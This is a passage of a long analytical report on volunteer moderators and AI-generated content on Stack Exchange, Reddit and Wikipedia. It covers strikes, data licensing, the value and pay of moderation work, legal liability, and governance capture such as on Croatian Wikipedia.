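| A say in major changes to the sites | Staff seek feedback before releasing a test version | Staff weigh it against other evidence |
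| A remedy if the company breaks its agreement with moderators | Moderators can vote that it has done so | The company must undo the action and apologise, but pays no penalty |

The strikers won back most, but not all, of the authority they had lost over AI-written posts. Moderators had previously relied on their own judgment and could suspend someone for 30 days without warning. Now they had to work from approved lists and normally start with a warning. Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reshaping platform governmentality* that the settlement reinforced discipline on the site through confidential signs and revised procedures, and also changed the platform's technology. For example, the company agreed to show a notice about the AI ban to people who paste text into the answer box, because many suspended users had not known about the ban.

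Before the strike, staff could privately order moderators to leave a category of posts alone. Afterwards, the company promised that staff would order moderators to take actions affecting other users only if a public policy supported those actions. This gave the community a little more say in how the company makes its rules.

The voting procedure would be hard to use. Under the provisional figures, at least 20% of the 541 moderators, or about 108, had to vote, and 90% of those voting had to agree. That is more than twice as many voters as had taken part in the vote on ending the strike. At that turnout, a dozen votes against could be enough to clear the company. The negotiators had not settled the figures, which might have changed later.

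Users also wondered how committed the company was to its promises. According to Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Moderation strike* (2023), Beaudette promised "best efforts" to honour the letter and spirit of the agreement, and several people asked the chief executive to endorse it too. Their request was reasonable because in 2019 much had depended on one executive who later left.

### The data dump and the OpenAI deal

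The first serious test concerned the data dump, a downloadable copy of everything people have posted publicly on the network. The company had stopped publishing it shortly before the strike, while planning to charge AI developers for data. Contributors were angry because they had written their answers on the understanding that anyone could reuse them. Volunteers had used earlier dumps to make offline copies for prisoners and people in places such as Antarctica.

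The company resumed the dumps under the agreement, but in July 2024 it stopped uploading them to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, and moved them to its own website. To download them, people now had to log in and agree not to use the data to train large language models. Individuals could still get the data for free, so the company could argue that it had kept its word. But users no longer had an open copy that the company could not restrict, which many of them had wanted.

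The agreement gave users even less help in May 2024, when Stack Overflow announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to the site's content. The consultation rules covered policies for moderators and changes to the site, so they didn't apply to a business deal. Some users tried to delete their best answers or replace them with protests. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of those users.

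These users discovered how little one person can achieve by leaving. Everyone who posts on Stack Exchange grants a permanent licence to the text, so they cannot withdraw their answers when they leave. The company can keep earning money from 15 years of work after the people who wrote it have gone. A strike threatens future contributions, which may matter less to the company than they used to. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that Stack Overflow now gets about as much new content as it did when it launched in 2008.

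Moderators were not satisfied either. In *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024), one of the site's 27 elected moderators complained that the company had announced a long series of badly planned features since the strike, while the community was still asking for the same things it had requested years earlier. The company has since consulted moderators on some products, such as its trial of AI-drafted answers, but it still gives them no way to switch off AI Assist.

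### Was AI the cause?

Wu and colleagues argue that AI triggered the strike but was not its only cause. They analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy discussion site and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. People repeatedly brought up Cellio's removal, vague announcements and decisions the company had made alone. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have led to a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

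Moderators almost went on strike in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Their 2023 demands were mostly about consultation and access to data, and only one was about their freedom to remove AI posts.

The interviews can't show what would have happened without AI. The researchers contacted 195 people, some through the strikers' own Discord server, and interviewed the 14 who agreed between August 2024 and April 2025. Nearly all had been active for at least five years, which makes them the most likely to remember old quarrels. Newcomers might have told a simpler story about a flood of bad answers. People also tend to find a pattern in a dispute when they look back on it. The anger of 2019 and the AI policy were probably both necessary for the strike. The anger didn't lead to a strike until there was a new provocation, and a company that moderators trusted might have avoided a strike over the AI policy.

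A company planning an AI feature might satisfy moderators who object only to AI by improving the product, but if moderators object to having no say, even an excellent product could set off a dispute.

### The Reddit blackout

Reddit's moderators protested during the same weeks, with a different result. On April 18, 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for outside programs' access to its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, objected to giving valuable data for free to some of the world's largest companies, which were using it to train AI.

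The price also affected apps that many people used to read and moderate Reddit. Christian Selig, who developed the popular app Apollo, calculated that he would have to pay about $20 million a year. Moderators of r/Blind, a community for blind and visually impaired people, warned that they could not moderate from their phones without such apps.

Reddit made its main concessions before the protest began. From the start it had promised free access for developers of moderation tools, and on June 7 it exempted non-commercial apps that focus on accessibility. Two small apps for blind users, RedReader and Dystopia, survived as a result. But the exemption for moderation tools did not cover general-purpose apps like Apollo, which many moderators used and which had to pay.

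On June 12 more than 7,000 subreddits closed to the public or stopped accepting posts. The closures contributed to a temporary outage of the site. Google searches kept returning Reddit pages that people could not open, and a senior Google executive admitted to staff that users were "not quite happy" with the results. The organisers had planned to reopen after 48 hours, but many communities stayed closed longer.

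Reddit then warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their communities private. Many reopened. Some protested in other ways, and r/Art for a time allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Others marked their communities as adult content, which kept advertisements off them, and Reddit removed some of the moderators responsible. The new prices took effect at the end of June, and Apollo shut down.

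Reddit lost some expertise when it replaced moderators. Some moderators of r/AccidentalRenaissance, where people post photographs that happen to resemble Renaissance paintings, had studied art history. After Reddit removed them and advertised for successors, one former moderator complained that the photographs no longer looked Renaissance at all. Worse photographs are not a serious problem, but if Reddit had replaced a moderator who was a pharmacist with someone who knew nothing about beta blockers, readers might not have noticed the difference until somebody was hurt.

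Reddit later made a similar protest much harder. During the blackout, moderators could turn their public communities private on their own authority, but since September 2024 they have needed the company's permission. Reddit had found that instant closures could disrupt the whole site and wanted to stop moderators from using them that way. Moderators can still restrict posting briefly, for example when a community is under attack.

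Even the concession on moderation tools will not last in its original form, because Reddit is closing its public API. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, asks whether Reddit's Developer Platform can absorb years of moderation code that volunteers wrote in another programming language. The end of the protests did not cause this loss of access, since Reddit is also trying to keep out AI scrapers. But the 2023 promise did not oblige Reddit to keep the API open when its plans changed.

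### Why one strike won more than the other

Reddit's moderators had done better in earlier strikes. In July 2015, after the company dismissed an employee who helped communities run celebrity interviews, more than 2,000 subreddits went on strike. Matias (2016) writes in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* that the strike forced Reddit to meet the moderators' demands, and Frey and Schneider credit moderators with bringing down the chief executive. In 2021 communities closed again over Reddit's hiring of a controversial politician, and the company soon ended that person's employment.

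The difference probably depends largely on how much each concession would cost the company. A company can part with an executive or a new employee at little cost. Letting Stack Overflow's moderators delete AI answers also cost Stack Exchange almost nothing, and may have improved what it had to sell. Reddit's API prices were part of a plan to make money from its data before it sold shares to the public. Giving up that plan could have cost Reddit far more than a few weeks of closed forums.

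The strikers also used different tactics. Stack Exchange's moderators stopped doing work that staff could not easily take over, so their absence did more harm as the backlog grew. Reddit's moderators mostly blocked access to their communities. Closing a popular subreddit got attention within hours, but Reddit could end the protest simply by changing a setting to reopen the communities.

With so few cases, other explanations are possible. Stack Exchange's strikers had elected negotiators and a short list of demands, whereas thousands of subreddits each decided for themselves when to reopen. Reddit is also much bigger, so it had more potential replacement moderators.

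A strike over AI answers on Reddit would therefore start from a weak position. Moderators would be demanding a change that would affect the company's search advertising, and they could no longer close their communities to get it. They could still stop removing spam and bad advice, but on a medical forum that would endanger the patients they want to protect, so a conscientious pharmacist who moderates one might refuse to take part.

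### Making a promise hard to break

Wu and colleagues recommend binding mechanisms and credible exit as remedies. One binding mechanism they suggest is to give a community representative on the company's board a veto over platform-wide changes to moderation policy. With such a veto in place, the company could not have sent moderators the private AI policy of May 2023 without the community's consent.

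Whether such a mechanism works depends on details such as the threshold for participation. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on a change to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of active users, or about 60 million people, took part. Only about 600,000 voted. Facebook could therefore offer a vote without much risk of having to obey it. By contrast, Frey and Schneider describe a website in Madrid where the city council must consider any proposal that 1% of the population supports. Users can realistically reach that threshold, although the council can still reject the proposal.

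Credible exit means that a community could move elsewhere and carry on. A company that believes its users could leave has a reason to listen to them, so they may never have to. Since 2019, Stack Exchange users have been trying to build such an alternative in Codidact, a nonprofit question-and-answer site. It gives users more say, but it has few volunteers, and its developers are in different time zones. One person who helped set up a new site told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

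MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, prepared better. Its founders had run it independently since 2009, and when it joined the Stack Exchange network in 2013, a separate nonprofit kept the rights to its name and web address. The agreement lets the nonprofit leave at any time and take the site's data with it. The mathematicians negotiated these terms when the company wanted them to join, which put them in a much stronger position to ask for concessions than they would have been in during a dispute.

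If they left, they would still have to pay for servers and find software, but readers would follow the familiar address to the new site, whereas anyone looking for r/FamilyMedicine will go on finding Reddit. Communities on Reddit can't copy this arrangement unless the company agrees, though they can keep a mailing list or a chat server elsewhere. The strikers at Stack Exchange could organise quickly because they had a place to talk that the company did not run.

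With a recent open data dump of all the posts, volunteers can start a rival site without asking people to write everything again. After the strike, some Stack Exchange contributors began sharing copies of the dump directly between their own computers so that the company could not withdraw it. The licence is permanent, so authors cannot take back their answers, but anyone can republish them with credit. This gives a well-organised community much more power than an individual user.

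### Whether the owner should have the last word

A company's managers can reply that they are entitled to decide. The company pays for the servers, employs the engineers, and answers to investors and the courts. If its AI tells a patient to stop a beta blocker and she has a heart attack, her family will probably sue the company, not the volunteers. A veto would let moderators block a decision without bearing the consequences. The moderators also knew when they volunteered that someone else owned the site.

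Reddit had a strong case in 2023. It had been bearing the cost of apps that earned money from its data, and it had no duty to continue. Moderators who closed their communities also shut out millions of readers, most of whom had no vote on the protest.

Ownership is a less convincing reason to defer to the company when the dispute is about whether an AI answer is dangerous. The company profits from the feature, so it has an interest in judging the risks to be small, and owning the server gives it no knowledge of heart drugs. Similarly, the owner of a private hospital can decide which services to offer, but would be unwise to overrule the pharmacist on how to stop a medicine.

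An owner can also make binding commitments without giving up control of the business. Reddit could promise in its terms that medical moderators may exclude a short list of dangerous subjects from its AI answers, and that it will give them 90 days' notice before changing this right. Moderators would have no say over prices, advertising or the rest of the search engine. The promise would protect moderators better if they could take a breach to an independent arbitrator instead of having to organise a strike each time.

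A nonprofit owner may find such promises easier to make, but it can also break them. The Wikimedia Foundation used superprotect to overrule its volunteers in 2014, although it paused its AI summaries in 2025 after complaints alone. Wikipedia's editors had leverage in both disputes because anyone may copy the encyclopedia and its software and start again elsewhere, and the Foundation would struggle to run the original site without its editors.

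## Workload, pay and the reasons people volunteer

Even a binding promise from Reddit would do little good if the pharmacist had no time to use it. She would have to check AI answers on top of the moderating she already does for free.

### What moderators' time was worth in 2020

The best-known estimate of this work, *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022), predates ChatGPT and uses moderation logs from 126 subreddits. The logs record each action, who took it and when. Two-thirds of the subreddits already published their logs, and the researchers recruited most of the others by writing to 400 randomly chosen communities. Excluding bots, the logs contained more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people.

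The logs show when an action ended but not when it began. If a moderator took two actions within 60 seconds, the researchers counted the gap as time spent on the second. After a longer gap, they used the moderator's median time for that kind of action. They then looked at how moderators' time related to public signs of activity, such as how often a moderator posted comments marked as official, and used that relationship to estimate the hours of all 21,522 active moderators on Reddit.

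Reddit's volunteer moderators worked a total of at least 466 hours a day. Content moderators in the US charged a median of $20 an hour on Upwork, a site for freelancers, so a year of this work was worth about 466 × 365 × $20, or $3.4 million. That was 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. At the median rate in the Philippines, the work would have been worth $1 million.

The busiest tenth of moderators in the logs accounted for 68% of the total moderating time. Each of them spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day, while the median moderator spent ten seconds a day.

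The estimate is a minimum because the logs don't cover messages to members, debates among moderators, the writing of bots, or reading that leads to no action. The method is especially poor at measuring slow decisions, and overseeing AI would involve many of them. If the pharmacist spends ten minutes comparing an answer with a drug's leaflet and then removes it, the estimate counts only her median time for a removal, which may be a few seconds.

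Reddit has grown since then. It reported revenue of $2.2 billion for 2025, and *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total for the four quarters to September 2026 at about $3.09 billion. The $3.4 million would be about 0.1% of that, but this share is too low because a bigger site needs more moderating. Daily users have risen from 52 million to 130 million. If moderators' hours had risen in proportion, their work would cost about $8.5 million at the same rate, which is still less than 0.3% of revenue.

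### How AI text adds to the load

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 people who use sites such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They also interviewed 11 users, including one moderator, who described moderators as "stretched thin" and said he and his friends couldn't be certain whether people or AI had written the posts they moderated. A second moderator withdrew before the interview, saying he had decided to leave his community.

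One moderator's account can't show how much work AI has added, but it fits what the 15 moderators in the earlier Reddit interviews described. The survey also suggests that members want moderators to do more. In open-ended answers, 38 people asked for stricter controls on AI text, which volunteers would mostly have to enforce. Many moderators were already burning out and quitting, according to research that Alipour and colleagues cite.

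On Wikipedia, people can now generate a bad article much faster than anyone can check it. Ilyas Lebleu told 404 Media in 2025 that this was a problem unless editors could delete such articles as quickly. If generating an article takes two minutes and checking each of its ten citations takes three, an hour of generating articles creates 15 hours of checking. Even Wiki Education's paid staff needed a month to check their flagged articles.

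### Fewer people to do the checking

While AI creates more to check, it is also drawing people away from the sites. The decline is steepest on Stack Overflow, where Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took monthly counts from the public data tool:

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
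| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts vary somewhat with the date of the query. Another count for December 2025 was 3,862 questions, down 78% from a year earlier. The counts also leave out deleted questions, and people have had longer to delete old ones, so the real decline is probably steeper.

AI can't explain all of the decline, because the number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT was released. Many programmers blame moderators and experienced users who closed questions quickly and were unfriendly to beginners. But the site still received more than 100,000 questions a month in late 2022, before the collapse.

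Stack Overflow gets about 32 new questions a day, so its volunteers have far less to moderate. They would have more time to oversee AI if the experts stayed, but many seem to be leaving. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Earlier studies differed on who was leaving. Wu and colleagues cite one in which activity fell most among new users and another in which heavy users' answers declined most in number and quality.

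Experts on question-and-answer sites need newcomers' questions to answer. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting the question, an expert has less reason to visit. If experts stop visiting, wrong answers on the site could stay uncorrected for longer, leading more people to turn to the chatbot. Those experts would no longer be there to spot the chatbot's mistakes, and its replies are private anyway, whereas on a public page somebody could comment that a solution stopped working in version 3.

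Pang and colleagues' survey points to a similar loss. Respondents reported commenting, answering and asking less than before AI tools, with the largest drop in commenting, which people often use to point out what is wrong with an answer. The sizes of these drops are unreliable because respondents were recalling their own habits and the researchers found many of them through online survey exchanges.

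Stack Overflow disputes the most pessimistic view of the site. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company as saying that 64% of respondents to its developer survey visit less often for simple questions. The company adds that developers also report asking harder questions and coming to the site to verify AI answers. If so, the site may keep a small group of people who are unusually good at checking AI. However, the company didn't say how many came to verify AI answers, and fewer than a thousand questions a month allows only a modest amount of checking.

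Wikipedia has been much more stable. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell from a peak of more than 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 in 2013, then recovered to around 40,000. The decline came long before chatbots, and critics attributed it partly to strict rules and hostile treatment of newcomers. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, partly because search engines and chatbots were answering people directly. Editors usually start as readers, so a shortage of new editors could follow some years later.

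### Reputation, tools and a say in decisions

Recognition costs almost nothing, and experiments on Wikipedia suggest that it motivates volunteers. Jana Gallus (2017) gave a purely symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers on German Wikipedia, which raised the share still editing the following month by about 20%. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) gave "barnstars", badges that editors award each other as thanks, to a random group of English Wikipedia's most productive editors. Over the next 90 days, the recipients did about 60% more work than similar editors who received none.

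Experts may want a different kind of recognition. Yan Chen and colleagues (2023) asked several thousand academic economists to comment on Wikipedia articles. About 45% were willing when the invitation made no special appeal, and mentioning that Wikipedia might cite their own work raised interest by 13%. But a pharmacist who moderates under a pseudonym can't put the work on her CV. Stack Overflow recently brought back Developer Story, a profile where programmers can show employers what they have contributed. A similar record might help attract medical reviewers willing to use their real names.

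Badges can also reward careless work. Stack Overflow awards them for completing reviews, and some users clicked through reviews without reading the posts. The company responded by mixing in posts whose verdict it already knew and suspending people from reviewing if they got too many wrong. A medical forum could hide a few known dangerous answers among those it asks volunteers to check. Some of Pang and colleagues' interviewees wanted badges for finding sources and improving old posts, which would reward slower work.

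Better tools make volunteering less tedious. Reddit's Post Guidance, for example, reduced the number of bad posts that reached moderators. Li and colleagues suggest that moderators demand as many hours of engineering as they volunteer. For 2020, that would be about 82 full-time engineers. At $300,000 a year each, they would cost about $25 million. That is 3% of what Reddit spent on research and development in 2025, which was $783 million according to edgar.tools, a republisher of company filings. But a company can also fill the time that volunteers save with more AI output to check.

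The evidence on giving volunteers a real say in decisions comes mostly from cases where they lacked one. Stack Exchange's moderators, for example, went on strike after the company had made decisions alone for years. This suggests that a say would do more to keep existing volunteers than to attract new ones, because a newcomer with a coding problem has probably never thought about who governs the site. Giving volunteers a say has no direct financial cost, but the company may lose a lot of money if they use it to block a profitable feature.

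### Stipends, paid reviewers and a share of the income

A stipend is a small regular payment that isn't meant to match a wage. Paying $100 a month to the busiest tenth of Reddit's active moderators would cost about $2.6 million a year, based on Li and colleagues' 2020 count. Companies could also hire professionals. The median US pharmacist earned about $66 an hour in 2024. At that rate, reviewing a sample of 300 AI answers a month, which takes ten hours, would cost about $7,900 a year.

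Paid moderators would be available when volunteers were tired, and Li and colleagues report that some moderators have expressed interest in asking Reddit to hire commercial moderators to help them. But paid moderators work for the company, which can tell them what to overlook. They would also know less about a particular forum, such as why a recovery community forbids all advice on doses. It might be sensible for professionals to check drug facts while volunteers decide what their forum allows.

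AI companies pay Reddit for posts that volunteers have helped to keep readable, so volunteers could ask for some of that money. Reddit reports these payments under "other revenue", which is mainly data licensing, according to PPC Land's *reddit hits 726m revenue as ai powered ads drive 70 growth*. Rijo reports that this category brought in $48 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a tenth of the category's revenue would be about $19 million a year.

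None of these schemes would be expensive for Reddit:

| Scheme | Yearly cost | Share of $3.09 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the 2020 hours at $20 an hour | $3.4 million | 0.1% |
| Pay for the 2020 hours at a pharmacist's wage | $11 million | 0.4% |
| $100 a month for the busiest tenth of moderators | $2.6 million | 0.1% |
| As many hours of engineering as moderators worked in 2020 | $25 million | 0.8% |
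| A tenth of "other revenue" | $19 million | 0.6% |

Deciding who should receive the licensing money is harder. Moderators remove bad posts, but other members write most of the good ones, which AI companies buy. One person Pang and colleagues interviewed, who writes posts but doesn't moderate, felt betrayed because the platform sold the work and paid nothing for it. If Reddit shared all of the income among its 130 million daily users, each would get about $1.50 a year.

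The $19 million would be better spent on a fund for communities. At $7,900 each, it could pay for a part-time professional reviewer in about 2,400 communities, and moderators would choose the reviewer. But at the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million still to earn from long contracts, mostly for content licensing. That is less than a year of "other revenue" at the latest rate, so the fund would depend on AI companies signing new contracts.

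### Whether pay drives volunteers away

Economists have long worried that paying people for a good deed can make them less willing to do it, an effect called crowding out. Someone who moderates a medical forum to help patients may feel differently about the work once it becomes a job that pays two dollars an hour. Other people can also no longer tell whether she does it out of kindness.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) tested how payment affects volunteers' effort with Israeli high-school students collecting door to door for charity. Unpaid students collected the most, those offered an amount equal to 10% of what they raised collected less, and those offered 1% collected the least. Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette (1999) found a similar pattern in a survey of Swiss volunteers. Receiving any payment was associated with about four fewer hours of volunteering a month, but larger payments were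 associated with more hours. Because these were survey data, people who received payments may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Studies of rewards for blood donation have had more mixed results. In an experiment in Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered some people about $7 to become donors. Among women, 30% of those offered payment agreed, compared with 52% of those who weren't. The offer had no clear effect on men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of actual donations and found that 18 of 19 types of reward increased donations.

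None of these people were checking an expert's work. Google Answers, a service where people paid for answers from 2002 to 2006, is a closer comparison. One study found that its answers were typically better than those on free sites and that paying more improved them. In a later field experiment, higher prices led to longer but not better answers, while answerers with better reputations gave better answers.

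The evidence suggests that a token payment to each moderator would be the riskiest choice. Paying a proper wage to a separate group of reviewers is safer because it doesn't turn anyone's hobby into a badly paid job, but it could still annoy volunteers who do similar work for nothing. Paying into a community's fund may avoid some of the problem, as the charity option did in Sweden. Not every volunteer objects to money. The moderator whom Pang and colleagues interviewed joked that nobody would refuse to do more moderating for a small cut of the platform's income.

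### When volunteering becomes employment

America Online (AOL), the largest US internet provider of the 1990s, relied on thousands of volunteers to run its chat rooms and message boards. In return, they got free or cheaper access, which was valuable while AOL charged by the hour. AOL trained them, assigned them shifts and had them report their hours. In 1999, two former volunteers sued, arguing that people who worked like employees should have received at least the minimum wage. AOL ended the programme in 2005 and later agreed to a $15 million settlement, which a court approved in 2010, so there was no final ruling on whether the volunteers had been employees.

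Under US law, whether someone is an employee depends on what they do, not what they call themselves. The Supreme Court held in 1947 that someone who works purely for their own purposes, without expecting pay, isn't an employee. In 1985 it found that people who worked in a religious foundation's businesses for food and housing were employees, even though they insisted they were volunteers. The Department of Labor also takes the view that people generally can't volunteer for a for-profit company.

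An ordinary Reddit moderator would have a weak claim to be an employee, because she chooses her own hours, writes her forum's rules and can quit without telling anyone. In 2015 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that people who wrote reviews for Yelp were its employees.

The claim would be stronger if Reddit asked the pharmacist to check 300 AI answers a month, trained her, set deadlines and gave her a free premium account. She would be testing the company's product under its direction, much as AOL's volunteers staffed its chat rooms. Quotas, training and deadlines would also make her oversight more reliable, so a company that wants dependable reviewers would be wise to hire them and let volunteers set their own pace. The Wikimedia Foundation faces less risk because the law gives people more freedom to volunteer for nonprofits. Other countries have their own tests for who counts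 as an employee.

### Who is liable for a harmful answer

Suppose the pharmacist approves the beta-blocker answer by mistake, and the woman with angina has a heart attack. If the answer came from Reddit's own AI, her family would have an obvious reason to sue Reddit, which designed the feature and has far more money than a volunteer. They might also sue the pharmacist.

If another member had written the answer, a US law known as Section 230 would probably protect her. It stops courts from treating websites, or people who use them, as the publisher of something somebody else wrote. She would have less protection for her own words, including a "checked by a pharmacist" label or any sentence she adds to the answer. It is also much less clear whether the law protects a company from claims about text its own AI produced.

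The family would still have to show that she owed the patient a duty of care and was careless. Working for free doesn't rule out such a duty. In 2017 an English court held that an architect who had helped friends with a garden project for free could owe them one, although she later won the case. Another US law shields many volunteers from claims of ordinary carelessness, but only if they serve a nonprofit or a government body and receive no more than $500 a year beyond their expenses. Reddit's moderators don't qualify, and a stipend of $100 a month would put a nonprofit's volunteer over the limit.

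A company can also become responsible for what its volunteers do. A photo agency sued the blogging site LiveJournal over pictures that volunteer moderators had approved for a celebrity gossip community. In 2017 a US appeals court ruled that the moderators might count as LiveJournal's agents, depending on how much control LiveJournal had over them. The company had given them rules and put a paid employee in charge of them. This was a copyright case, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that giving volunteers detailed instructions on AI answers is risky.

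Before approving anything, the pharmacist could ask Reddit to promise in writing to pay her legal costs and any damages, and check whether her professional insurance covers the work. The label on an answer could also read "Volunteers found none of these five known dangers", which is easier to defend than "safe".

### Whether companies should get this work for free

A strong objection to asking volunteers to oversee a company's AI is that making a product safe is part of its cost, which the company should pay. Reddit earns advertising money from its search, so it should pay to deal with any dangerous advice its AI gives. A drug company can't ask patients' groups to test its medicines for free. Pang and colleagues argue that platforms, not volunteers, should take the main responsibility for governing content. Free labour might also weaken a company's incentive to fix its AI, because the company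 wouldn't have to pay people to catch the mistakes.

One reply is that moderators already protect their communities without pay, and many would rather decide what their members see than leave it to the company. The pharmacist removes bad advice about beta blockers because a patient might follow it, and the same reason applies when an AI wrote the advice. If Reddit let her keep such answers out of her forum, she would gain control and might even save time, because she could exclude a topic in minutes instead of spending hours reading hundreds of answers.

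This reply works well for AI answers that appear in her own forum, but it is much less convincing for answers that Reddit shows to people searching elsewhere on the site. Checking those answers wouldn't give her more control over her community, and she would be doing the work of Reddit's quality department. Reddit should pay for that checking, even if some volunteers would happily do it for nothing.

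## Whom moderators represent, and who checks them

A pharmacist who reviews AI answers decides what other people can read, whether or not she is paid. Someone who liked an answer may reasonably ask what gave her the right to remove it. Her decisions are legitimate if the people they affect have reason to accept them even when they disagree. Legitimacy is different from correctness, because a fair process can end in a mistake and an impostor can give good advice about beta blockers.

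### Three grounds for accepting a decision

People might accept the pharmacist's decision because she knows more about drugs than they do, because members elected her, or because she followed an open procedure, with public rules that anyone can question and help to change. Each platform offers a different mixture:

| Platform | Expertise | Election | Open procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Varies by forum, and moderators need no credentials | None | Moderators may decide in private |
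| Stack Exchange | Users earn powers mainly by answering well | Members elect moderators | Members debate policy in public, but the signs of AI use are secret |
| Wikipedia | Claims need sources, but editors need no credentials | Editors choose administrators | Anyone can join the discussions that set policy |

Expertise supports a moderator's claim to decide questions of fact, but not what a forum should allow. Members could vote on that, although readers who aren't members would have no say. An open procedure lets outsiders take part, but it favours people who have free time and know the rules.

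### How power concentrates

Early in the 20th century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that as a voluntary organisation grows, a few early members take control of it and start to serve their own interests. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". Shaw and Hill tested it in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using every edit from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis at Wikia, a company that hosts websites anyone can edit.

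Wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators as they grew. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors, the odds of adding an administrator were 19% lower. Administrators in larger wikis also did more of the administrative work and reversed more edits by experienced contributors, even after accounting for how active everyone was.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The paper estimates that a 1% increase in accounts was associated with a 5% increase in reversals of experienced contributors' edits. If that held as a wiki doubled in size, such reversals would increase about thirtyfold. Also, reversing an edit isn't necessarily an abuse of power, and some of the wikis stayed much more democratic than others. Still, the study gives good reason to expect that, without rules to prevent it, whoever first had the power to remove AI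 answers would keep it.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

A small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and used it to spread far-right bias and disinformation. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) to find out why this happened there but not on the similar Serbian Wikipedia.

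The founding editors of Croatian Wikipedia became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a new group took over. For a time, its leader was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint administrators. A second administrator coordinated allies in private chats and installed friendly colleagues. Two of them became "checkusers", who can see technical data used to detect when one person is running several accounts. According to an interviewee, one of the two later fabricated such data.

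Croatian Wikipedia had no written process for removing an administrator and no finished policy on blocking people. One administrator used a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Croatia's fascist regime ran a concentration and extermination camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War, but between 2017 and 2020 the site's article on Jasenovac described it as a "collection and labor camp".

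Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, but a request for comment in 2013 failed to solve the problem. The breakthrough came in November 2020, when the leading administrator, Kubura, was banned globally. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that Kubura had used fake accounts to manipulate discussions and elections. Volunteers did most of the work of removing the group, and new administrators began writing the missing rules. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's report. According to Smallbones (2021) in *Croatian Wikipedia*, the expert warned that nationalists could capture the site again and suggested choosing administrators jointly with the neighbouring Wikipedias.

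On Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, one of the founders early on made anyone who stayed for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two a bureaucrat, which produced a large team with mixed political views. The site also had a written process for removing administrators, and only people with established accounts could vote in elections, which made fake voters less useful.

Fifteen interviews about two websites can't prove which of these differences mattered most. Later events also make Serbian Wikipedia look less like a success. On March 30, 2026, the Foundation banned at least six of its administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia sites. It gave no public reasons, but Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier think a long controversy over nationalist bias probably influenced the decision (*Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, 2026).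 Good rules may have protected Serbian Wikipedia from a takeover without making its articles neutral.

Kharazian and colleagues also found that a large audience makes a community a more attractive target. If moderators of a medical forum could decide what Reddit's AI told millions of people about supplements, companies that sell supplements would have a strong reason to get their own people onto the moderation team.

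### When the whole forum is wrong

A forum can also do harm without a takeover if its moderators and members share a false belief. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the moderators of r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit that opposed pandemic restrictions, let false claims about vaccines and masks spread. In August 2021, moderators of hundreds of other communities asked Reddit to act against the misinformation. Reddit's chief executive at first defended allowing dissent, and more than 100 subreddits closed in protest. Reddit banned r/NoNewNormal on September 1, citing its members' disruption of other communities rather than their false medical claims.

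Elections would not have helped, because members who believed the claims would probably have voted for moderators who believed them too. Those moderators might remove an accurate AI answer about vaccines and leave up a dangerous one, with the community's approval. A community's support is therefore not enough to justify giving it control over medical answers that people outside it read.

### What members think of their moderators

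Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 1.89 million public posts and comments in which Reddit users discussed their own moderators (*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*). They came from 8,477 subreddits between January 2020 and June 2021. About 9% were positive, 51% neutral and 40% negative.

These figures probably understate moderators' popularity, because people whose posts were just removed have more reason to mention moderators than satisfied readers do. The model's labels also matched human labels only 72% of the time. The differences between communities are more informative. Members of the smallest communities used 6.1 times as much positive language about their moderators as members of the largest. People also thought better of a team after it added a moderator who was already an active member of the community.

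In most types of community, but not in news communities, removing an extra 3 percentage points of content was associated with a 9-point rise in the share of comments about moderators that were negative. A medical moderation team that began removing a lot of AI answers might therefore become unpopular even if every removal was right. Announcing a clear rule beforehand could help. Leibmann and colleagues found that opinions of moderators improved as soon as a community added a rule, though the effect usually faded after about six months.

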